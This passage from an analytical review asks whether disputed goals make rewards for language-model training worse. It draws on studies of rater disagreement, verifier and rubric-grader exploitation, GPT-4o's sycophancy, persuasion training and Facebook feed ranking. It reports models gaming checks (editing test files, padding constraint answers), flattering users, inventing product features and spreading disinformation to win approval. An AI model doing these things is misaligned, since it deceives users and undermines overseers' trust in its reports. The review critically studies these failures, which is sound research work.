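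Jiang and colleagues found that all three kinds of score correlated much less well with the human averages on items with high disagreement. For single responses, these were the 2 to 16 per cent with the highest entropy (15 to 120 of the 750 responses). For pairs, they were the 60 to 95 per cent on which the raters were most evenly split. Jiang and colleagues had expected a drop because developers train models mainly on examples that people agree about.

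Correlations would drop even if that had no effect. When raters are split evenly between two responses, the average difference between the responses is close to zero. In a set of such pairs, the human averages hardly vary, and much of the remaining variation comes from which 25 people happened to vote, which no scorer can predict.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that for each pair some true share of the population prefers the first response, that every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, and that 25 random people vote. One scorer knows every true share exactly. Another knows it with an error that has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points on every pair, divided or not. Their scores would correlate with the observed votes as follows:

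| | All pairs | Most divided pairs, about 60% of the total | Pairs with votes of 15–10 or closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faultless scorer** | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| **Scorer with the same error everywhere** | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The faultless scorer's correlation drops by almost half on the closest votes. The other scorer's correlation drops by more than two thirds, although it is exactly as accurate there as elsewhere. Selecting single responses by entropy has a similar effect, because entropy on a five-point scale is highest when every score gets the same number of votes, which makes the average exactly 3.

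Another finding from Jiang and colleagues supports this explanation. Correlations also fell when they selected items of similar quality, including pairs that many raters had marked as about equally good. Raters who call a pair a tie agree with each other, so disagreement is unlikely to have caused that drop. In both selections, the human averages lie close together.

Jiang and colleagues also note that reward models give different scores to responses that people rate equally on average, a point that does not depend on correlations. Zhang and colleagues' results for agreed ties fit this, since a well-calibrated model would give each response in a tie a chance near 0.5 of being preferred, not 0.66. But this error occurs on pairs where people agree.

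TASTE allows a more direct but very small comparison. Baig and colleagues turned their data into a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals. They kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Other researchers agreed with these labels about 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of 19 models, with 60 per cent, and the other 18 were indistinguishable from guessing.

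The models did badly even though the filters had removed much of the disagreement. One reason was that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the instructions had asked raters not to dwell on. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's prediction by as much as 25 points. Judgments of research proposals are hard to check, and this alone may be enough to make a model do badly.

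Among the 92 pairs, other researchers mostly backed the label on 63 and mostly opposed it on 16. Fable 5 matched 64 per cent of the labels in the first group and 56 per cent (9 of 16) in the second, while the second-best model, Kimi K3, did about equally well on both. Two more correct answers in the second group would have reversed Fable 5's gap. Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because each label in the second group is one researcher's opinion that most of the others reject. A model that predicted typical expert opinion perfectly would usually be marked wrong on those pairs.

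### When people accept more than one answer

A forced choice between two responses can make people look divided when they would have been happy with either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians to mark each response as acceptable or not. Malaysia suits the purpose because some questions there have several reasonable answers. For example, a Malaysian may say the country became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

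The study used 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt. On 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses each won approval from two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues conclude that a reward with a single winner would discard answers that have wide support and reflect coherent local or cultural viewpoints.

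But participants approved of most things. They marked 625 of 963 responses as acceptable, a rate of 0.649. If every judgement were an independent draw at that rate, the chance that a given response would win a majority would be

0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 = 0.717

and the chance that at least two of the three responses to a prompt would do so would be

0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 = 0.805

That predicts 86 prompts, and the study found 85. Chua and colleagues also used a stricter count, which included only prompts with at least two responses that all three participants accepted. They found 23, and independent draws would give about 20.

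Response A was the single winner on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, even though B received more approvals overall than A. Chua and colleagues present this as evidence that picking one winner distorts the pattern of support. However, 44 of the prompts had a tie for first place. If ties went to the earlier letter, the same calculation, using independent draws at each response's actual approval rate, would give A, B and C about 58, 35 and 14 wins. A's lead over B in wins therefore looks like a product of the tie-breaking rule.

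This doesn't mean that participants answered at random. They gave written reasons, and Chua and colleagues quote sensible ones, such as that a response explained the tension between Malay as a national language and the habits of private companies. But the counts would look much the same if no shared viewpoints existed. If there were rival viewpoints, the same people would repeatedly accept one kind of answer and reject another across prompts. Detecting that pattern would take more than three raters per prompt.

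It is also unclear whether a single winner would harm anyone here. If most people accept several answers, rewarding the most widely accepted one satisfies at least as many people as rewarding any other single answer. Answers would become less varied, but a person who asks one question and gets one acceptable answer may never notice.

### What follows for the first claim

Standard reward models do not reliably distinguish pairs of responses that people disagree about from pairs they agree about, at least in matters of taste. This is the best-supported finding here, and it is narrower than the claim that a disputed criterion leads to worse rewards than an agreed one that is just as easy to measure. A developer who looks only at the scores cannot see that a winning response has strong opponents, so the losses described by the theory are harder to notice. These experiments do not show that such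 losses occur, because none of them trained a chatbot on the scores and then asked the people who disagreed how satisfied they were with it.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker still, because reward models that were equally accurate everywhere could produce the same falling correlations. A better experiment would compare disputed items with agreed ones, matched on how much their content differs and how consistently each rater answers when asked twice. It would then measure how far the reward models fall short of the best that any scorer could achieve on each set. Requests that people disagree about refusing would suit this experiment better than necklaces or metaphors.

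## What happens when language models are trained on outcomes?

A badly chosen score does harm only when a developer trains a language model to raise it. Researchers have run such training with several kinds of reward, which can be roughly ordered by how much people agree on the goal. People agree most about code, which has to work, and a program can test whether it does. Medical and scientific answers should be true and useful, but people may disagree about what else they should be. People agree least about sales pitches, campaign messages and chatbot replies, which are rewarded for pleasing somebody, because other people may object to what pleases that person. Some of the worst failures come from training on code, although failures should be mildest there if disputed goals lead to worse rewards.

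### When a program checks the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, where the check compares an answer with a known solution, and for code, where it runs the code against tests. In both fields, people agree that the goal is a correct answer, but the check can accept a wrong one.

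Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes a model worse. Let p be the share of outputs that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct output, then

share of outputs that are correct = p × (1 − q)

The average reward is p, so training raises p and may raise or lower q. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average reward increases but the share of correct outputs falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Over any short stretch of training, correctness falls if p times the rise in q is larger than (1 − q) times the rise in p.

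Accepted errors can also multiply during training. As their share of the accepted outputs grows, they receive more of the reward, and training pushes the model harder to produce them. In a small simulated task, when 10 per cent of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness and reward rose together. When 30 per cent were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When 50 per cent were wrong, it fell throughout.

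Moya and colleagues also trained a very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the full reward by copying it. After training, 99.4 per cent of the model's outputs passed the check, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. This result doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the experimenters put the shortcut in every prompt and had given the model examples of it beforehand.

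A developer could not have spotted the problem from the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, outputs and rewards would look the same whether every accepted output was right or many were wrong. Detecting the errors therefore requires auditing accepted outputs by other means. In the digit task, a correction based on auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs brought correctness to 95.2 per cent. This remedy depends on auditors agreeing about what counts as a correct output, because auditors who disagreed would push the model in different directions.

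Error rates in real coding data are lower than in the digit task, but they aren't small. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts to fix software bugs from an existing coding model's training data. In 19.4 per cent of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the true fix on a case that the bug report described. Loose tests also seem to inflate the scores of published systems. A language model searched for wrong fixes that a benchmark's tests would accept, and found them for 28 tasks. On those tasks, the pass rate of 134 publicly submitted systems was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Tightening the tests is hard, since 61.9 per cent of the replacement tests that language models wrote rejected the true fix.

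Many of these wrong fixes may be incomplete repairs, but a model can also pass the tests without attempting a repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that a coding model retrieved an existing solution in 4.32 per cent of its attempts, and that 72 per cent of those attempts passed, about 12 per cent above the baseline. The researchers count this as reward hacking because of how the model obtained the solution, though a user who only wanted the bug fixed might not object.

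In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models are given an arithmetic puzzle but can also edit the file that tests their answer, a shortcut nobody would defend. The models that learned to cheat began doing so at about the point where their true success rate levelled off or dropped. The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems, though at lower rates on harder ones.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle to compare several ways of training a model. Models trained on example solutions, without the automatic test, seldom cheated but hardly improved at the arithmetic. A model trained on both the test and a learned reward based on the examples nearly matched the accuracy of training on a perfect check. It cheated briefly around step 30 and then almost stopped, even though a tenth of the examples contained cheating.

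A check can also work perfectly but cover too little of what was asked. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that combine a request with a constraint that a program can check. When one leading model was asked to explain something and include exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program gave this reply full marks, but it scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the constraint.

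Yoon and colleagues then trained small models, in five configurations, with the constraint check as the reward. On average, the models' constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality of their answers, as rated by a language model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Three publicly released OLMo 3 models also had higher constraint scores and lower quality after RLVR than before it. Their training covered other tasks as well, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

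These are the main counterexamples to the claim that disputed goals produce the bad rewards. They don't refute it outright, because training on a disputed goal with a check that is just as easy to game might turn out even worse. But they count as failures by even the strictest test, because five numbers don't help anyone who asked for an explanation.

### When a rubric grades the answer

For most medical questions, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A language model, acting as the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

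reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of the criteria

Rubric-based reinforcement learning can go wrong in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They had a panel of three stronger language models mark the same answers against the same rubrics to find the grader's mistakes, and compare answers without seeing a rubric to find gaps in the rubrics.

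They trained a model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs had identical settings otherwise. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

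If the grader newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65 per cent.

| | Medicine, weak grader | Medicine, strong grader | Science, weak grader | Science, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader's agreement with the panel before training** | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| **Exploitation rate** | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
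| **Change in overall quality when judges see no rubric (scale of 1 to 7)** | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same climb of about 25 points in medicine. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

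Most of the strong grader's 15–21 per cent exploitation rate appears to be ordinary error that training did not make worse, although Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a better grader reduces hacking without eliminating it. On the untrained model's medical answers, the strong grader wrongly credited 4.8 per cent of criteria and wrongly refused 3.2 per cent. The panel's marks imply that those answers met about 29 per cent of the rubric, so the grader must have credited about 31 per cent, and roughly 16 per cent of its credits were wrong before training. The comparison with the exploitation rate is rough, because that rate counts only new credits and only unanimous rejections. By the same arithmetic, about 31 per cent of the weak grader's credits were wrong before training, so its 65 per cent exploitation rate does require the model to have learned something about the grader's weaknesses.

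Some of the strong grader's apparent mistakes may be the panel's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The strong grader scored 80.2, and the three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. A language model sorted the mistakes into three kinds. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35 per cent, the grader credited something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related point in place of the one required. None of these mistakes looks like a difference of opinion about medicine.

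Other experiments confirm that a flaw in the grader is enough to make training go wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model with the same weak grader and tested it on questions from outside the training set. In medicine, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weak grader's score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell as the weak grader's rose. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. With about half the criteria ignored, the average score late in science training was 57.4 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent when the full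 rubric was used.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a grader. One version gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves, and another to answers that used particular words. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature, because training on good answers then spread that feature too. A model that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with a grader without the planted flaw. Patients don't want answers that praise themselves, so disagreement about what makes a good answer did not affect when the exploitation began or how much it lowered the score.

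### Omission or dispute?

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a perfect grader would not have solved. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

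The rubrics help to explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9 per cent to errors or other things it should avoid. It is much easier to list ten facts that belong in an answer about heart failure than to list every way the answer could be wrong or tedious. After training, the model's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5 per cent of the weight, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoidance (49.6, down from 51.6).

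The false claims reflect an omission from the rubric rather than a dispute about what makes a good answer. A loss of 0.85 points on the judges' scale corresponds to a little under one extra false claim per answer, which no side in a debate about medical advice wants. The same is probably true of relevance.

It is less clear how long an answer should be. A frightened patient may want three sentences, while a medical student may want every possible cause. Zhang and colleagues found in their study of chatbot responses that annotators often disagree about length. The trained model also lost most on length. A reader who cared only about completeness and accuracy, and cared about them equally, would slightly prefer the longer answers, because 1.07 is more than 0.85.

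The "rubric-free" judges also had criteria. Their instructions were to score five qualities, including conciseness, to pay special attention to factual accuracy, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions are sensible, but they replace the rubric's weights with different ones. The preference for the untrained model therefore reflects both a fault that everyone would recognise and a choice of weights that some readers would reject.

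The experiment cannot show how large each part is. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties for errors, though they name this as a natural next step. If such a rubric restored accuracy but readers still argued about length, that remaining argument would be the disputed part. The experiment also did not measure how far doctors or patients agree about the answers, so "partly agreed" describes the subject matter more than anything in the data.

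The model's main difficulty seems to have been guessing what the rubric contained. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the prompt, the panel judged that the untrained model met about 75 per cent of the medical rubrics' weight. Training with the weak grader, without showing the model the criteria, never raised that score above 38 per cent. They developed a warning signal from this by having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs this measure closely tracked the panel's score, and under the weak graders it stalled or reversed partway through training, while the training reward was still rising. But a developer who stops training at that point gets the best available match to the rubric, along with any omissions in it.

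### When approval is the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

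OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it trusted the users' response and released the model. It later said this was the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

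Users who enjoyed the update could fairly ask why the company's standard should override theirs. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality "can't capture every preference". Each user may also have had conflicting desires for praise now and for good advice. The company's first statement, as copied on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But OpenAI's accounts do not show how the users who liked the model felt about it a month later, so it is unclear whether those users had different values or had only formed a favourable first impression. The accounts also do not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

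Approval can mislead even when nobody disputes the goal. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises shoppers who want a product with a particular feature at the lowest price. The shoppers can't see the product details, so they have to rely on the chatbot. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something without the feature scores −1. A shopper who gets the feature scores the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

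A language model played the shoppers and rated the chatbot at the end of each conversation. As the chatbot was trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' true score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The ratings had been collected too early, before the shoppers could see what they had bought. Liang and colleagues then kept the simulated shoppers' preferences the same but let them see their purchases before giving a rating, and satisfaction and the true score rose together.

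A seller, though, may be content with the early rating. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronic products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose between them. The training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. The table gives the results for a version of the method that also taught the model to predict the audience's reasons. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50%, in percentage points. Another language model judged how many of the messages were harmful.

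| | Qwen3-8B: gain | Qwen3-8B: harmful messages | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** misrepresenting the product | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Elections:** populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
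| **Social media:** encouraging unsafe behaviour | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou describe these results as models trading alignment for competitive success. The best support is Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The paper's abstract reports this as an increase of 188.6 per cent, which sounds larger. The sales results are much weaker support. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, training added about three misleading pitches. Llama's social media results contradict the description, because its disinformation fell while its engagement rose.

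The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 per cent gain raised deception by 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures also combine one model's gain with the other model's side effects. Real people confirmed part of the result, choosing the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). These comparisons tested how appealing the pitches were but did not test whether they misled anyone.

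The dispute in this experiment is over whose interests count, whereas in the theory of RLHF it was among the raters. Even if the simulated customers agreed perfectly, the problem would remain, because the seller gets the sale while, as El and Zou point out, the public usually bears the harm of deception. Populist rhetoric, by far the most common of the five behaviours in the table, is a further complication because it is also the one that people are most likely to defend. Some voters want a candidate who attacks the establishment, and they would count the increase in such rhetoric as an improvement.

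### Do disputed goals bring different failures, or more of them?

Everyone agrees that a model has failed if it edits its own test file or answers a question with five numbers, while some people defend flattery, long medical answers and populist messages. Much of this difference follows from how agreed and disputed goals are defined, because when people agree on a goal, no one can welcome a result that misses it. The difference therefore does not show that disputed goals lead to worse rewards. It does suggest that failures on disputed goals are harder to catch, since the users who liked the new GPT-4o helped to persuade OpenAI to release it.

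Ordinary cheating still occurs when people disagree about the goal. The chatbot that made up 8K televisions and the model that made up news were both rewarded for pleasing people, and nearly everyone in their audiences would object if they learned the truth. Training on approval produces these failures as well as results that some people want.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of failure: models exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, take shortcuts in reasoning, exploit a grader's weaknesses, or tamper with tests or tools. On this account, the kind of failure depends on what the reward can detect and what the model can reach. The classification makes no reference to whether people agree on what counts as success. The fact that a chatbot has no test file to edit, and that flattery has no effect on a test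 suite, would explain most of the contrast between coding and conversation even if everyone wanted the same things from both.

Habits may also spread from one kind of task to another, because developers train a single model on many rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested how far a model follows whatever it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy then used the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 points.

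The gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, while similar gaps between users and other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. In a separate example, a late version of a model answered 4 when asked for an odd number, after seeing a stray note that its grader rewarded even numbers. These experiments did not include politically or morally disputed questions, but a model with this tendency might answer such questions to suit its grader, even if it learned the tendency on tasks with undisputed goals.

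These studies cannot show whether failures are also more frequent when the goal is disputed, because their percentages are not comparable. The 19.4 per cent for code is a share of attempts, the 65 per cent for medicine is a share of newly credited criteria, and the 4.8 per cent for social media is a share of posts.

The amount of training differs just as much. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs went through about 12,500 questions five times, with 16 answers per question each time, so the grader scored about a million answers. El and Zou's models went once through 1,024 items with two messages each, or about 2,000 messages. Models exploited the weak grader more as training continued, so the low rates of harm in *Moloch's Bargain* may be partly due to how little training the models received.

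None of these experiments compares agreed, partly agreed and disputed goals under equal optimisation effort. Mahmoud and colleagues kept every training setting the same but varied the grader and the subject. *Right in the Right Way* varied the reward on a single arithmetic puzzle, whose answer nobody disputes.

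## What did optimising social media feeds show?

Social media companies have optimised for outcomes on a far larger scale than any of these experiments, using outcomes from billions of people. They do it with a feed ranker, a system that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. People disagree about what a ranker should achieve. A good feed may be one that users enjoy, contains what they say they want, leaves them happier, does public life no harm, or makes money for the company. Researchers have measured several of these outcomes for the same rankers, so their results can show how often the same ranker does best by different standards.

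### How a ranker scores a post

According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026), Facebook gathers the posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, and a quick model narrows them to about 500. Other models predict what the user would do with each post, such as scroll past it or click on a link. Facebook turns the predictions into a relevance score and puts the highest-scoring posts first, with some adjustment for variety.

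Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, pieced together the 2018 version of the score from leaked documents and company statements for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In simplified form it was

score = closeness × Σ (points for an action × predicted probability of that action)

where closeness depends on the relationship between the people involved. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. An equally close friend has shared a political argument, which the user has a 5 per cent chance of liking, a 4 per cent chance of marking with an angry face and a 3 per cent chance of commenting on. Leaving out closeness, which is the same for both, the scores are

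photo: 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.60

argument: 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.15

A feed can rank an argument above a photo that the user is more likely to respond to, because some kinds of response earn more points than others. Machine learning estimates how likely each response is, but employees set the points, and so decide how many likes a comment is worth.

Narayanan describes engagement, meaning clicks, comments and similar actions, as a proxy for what companies really want, such as advertising revenue, satisfied users and perhaps civic benefits. A company cannot trace any of these to a single post, but it knows within seconds whether a user clicked. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to ranking them by expected watch time.

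### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), used internal documents to report a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

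The staff had little more than a month to set the points, according to an internal note that Metz described in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021). They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and the final formula cut the value of an interaction between strangers to 0.3 of the total. Many respondents also put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned 30 points, as much as a substantial comment. The staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. The points therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they found meaningful. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that a significant amount of research lay behind MSI and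 that the company had run three tests before the launch.

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But that summer Facebook's own surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were spreading while posts about animals or self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year, but political parties in several countries made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted from 50 to 80 per cent negative posts because of the new ranking. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually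 common among reshares.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with them.

The angry face was the clearest mistake. It had earned five points, like every other emoji reaction, and one employee had asked early on whether this would fill feeds with controversial posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. Facebook reduced the angry face to 1.5 points and then, in late 2020, to zero. Afterwards, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as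 before. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff chose between 0 and 0.5 points after asking the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

Giving angry faces zero points has little effect by itself. In the example above, it lowers the argument's score from 1.15 to 0.95, which is still higher than the photo's score because of the comments. By then, Facebook had also cut the points for a reshare to 1.5 but kept the points for comments high. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that this may have helped divisive posts, since they attract so many comments.

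Most of this looks like the result of using a poor proxy for an agreed goal. The new ranking didn't serve some rival idea of a good feed held by the users who thought their feeds had got worse or the parties that disliked their own negativity. Even the company lost nothing measurable when it stopped rewarding anger.

A real dispute appeared when staff proposed repairs, such as no longer boosting posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook had already done this for civic and health topics, after early tests showed that it helped reduce false content. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal in 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The company's interest in activity now conflicted with other people's interest in accurate posts, and measuring either one better would not have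 removed the conflict. There was also a partisan dispute. Brad Parscale, who led digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

### What people click and what they say they want

Users may click on posts they would rather not see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the difference between what users engage with and what they want to see on Twitter, now called X. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the company's engagement ranker would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

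The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. The ranker's tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than the newest tweets, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by the same amount. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranker's set would be more partisan than a random one from the newest set about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The ranker's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

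Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the ranker's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's experiments had already found that the ranker increased the time people spent on the site. How well the ranker did therefore depends on whether it is judged by time spent or by stated preference, and on whether the tweets are political.

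Ranking by stated preference instead also has a drawback, because part of what users ask for is to hear less from people they disagree with. Milli and colleagues took each user's twenty or so tweets and built a new feed from the ten that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranker's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the user's opponents hardly changed, and the new feed did not significantly improve how users felt about those opponents.

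Milli and colleagues reduced this problem with a small change to how they broke ties. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed had much less hostility and no extra tilt towards the reader's own side. The tie-break is a value judgement by the designer, although most users might never notice it. The pool of tweets was very small, and the engagement ranker had chosen about half of it. A company with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

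### Can a ranker change how people feel about opponents?

Showing people angrier posts matters more if it makes them more hostile to each other. Political scientists call hostility towards supporters of the other party affective polarisation. They often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, fewer reshares, or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, even though the chronological feed altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement.

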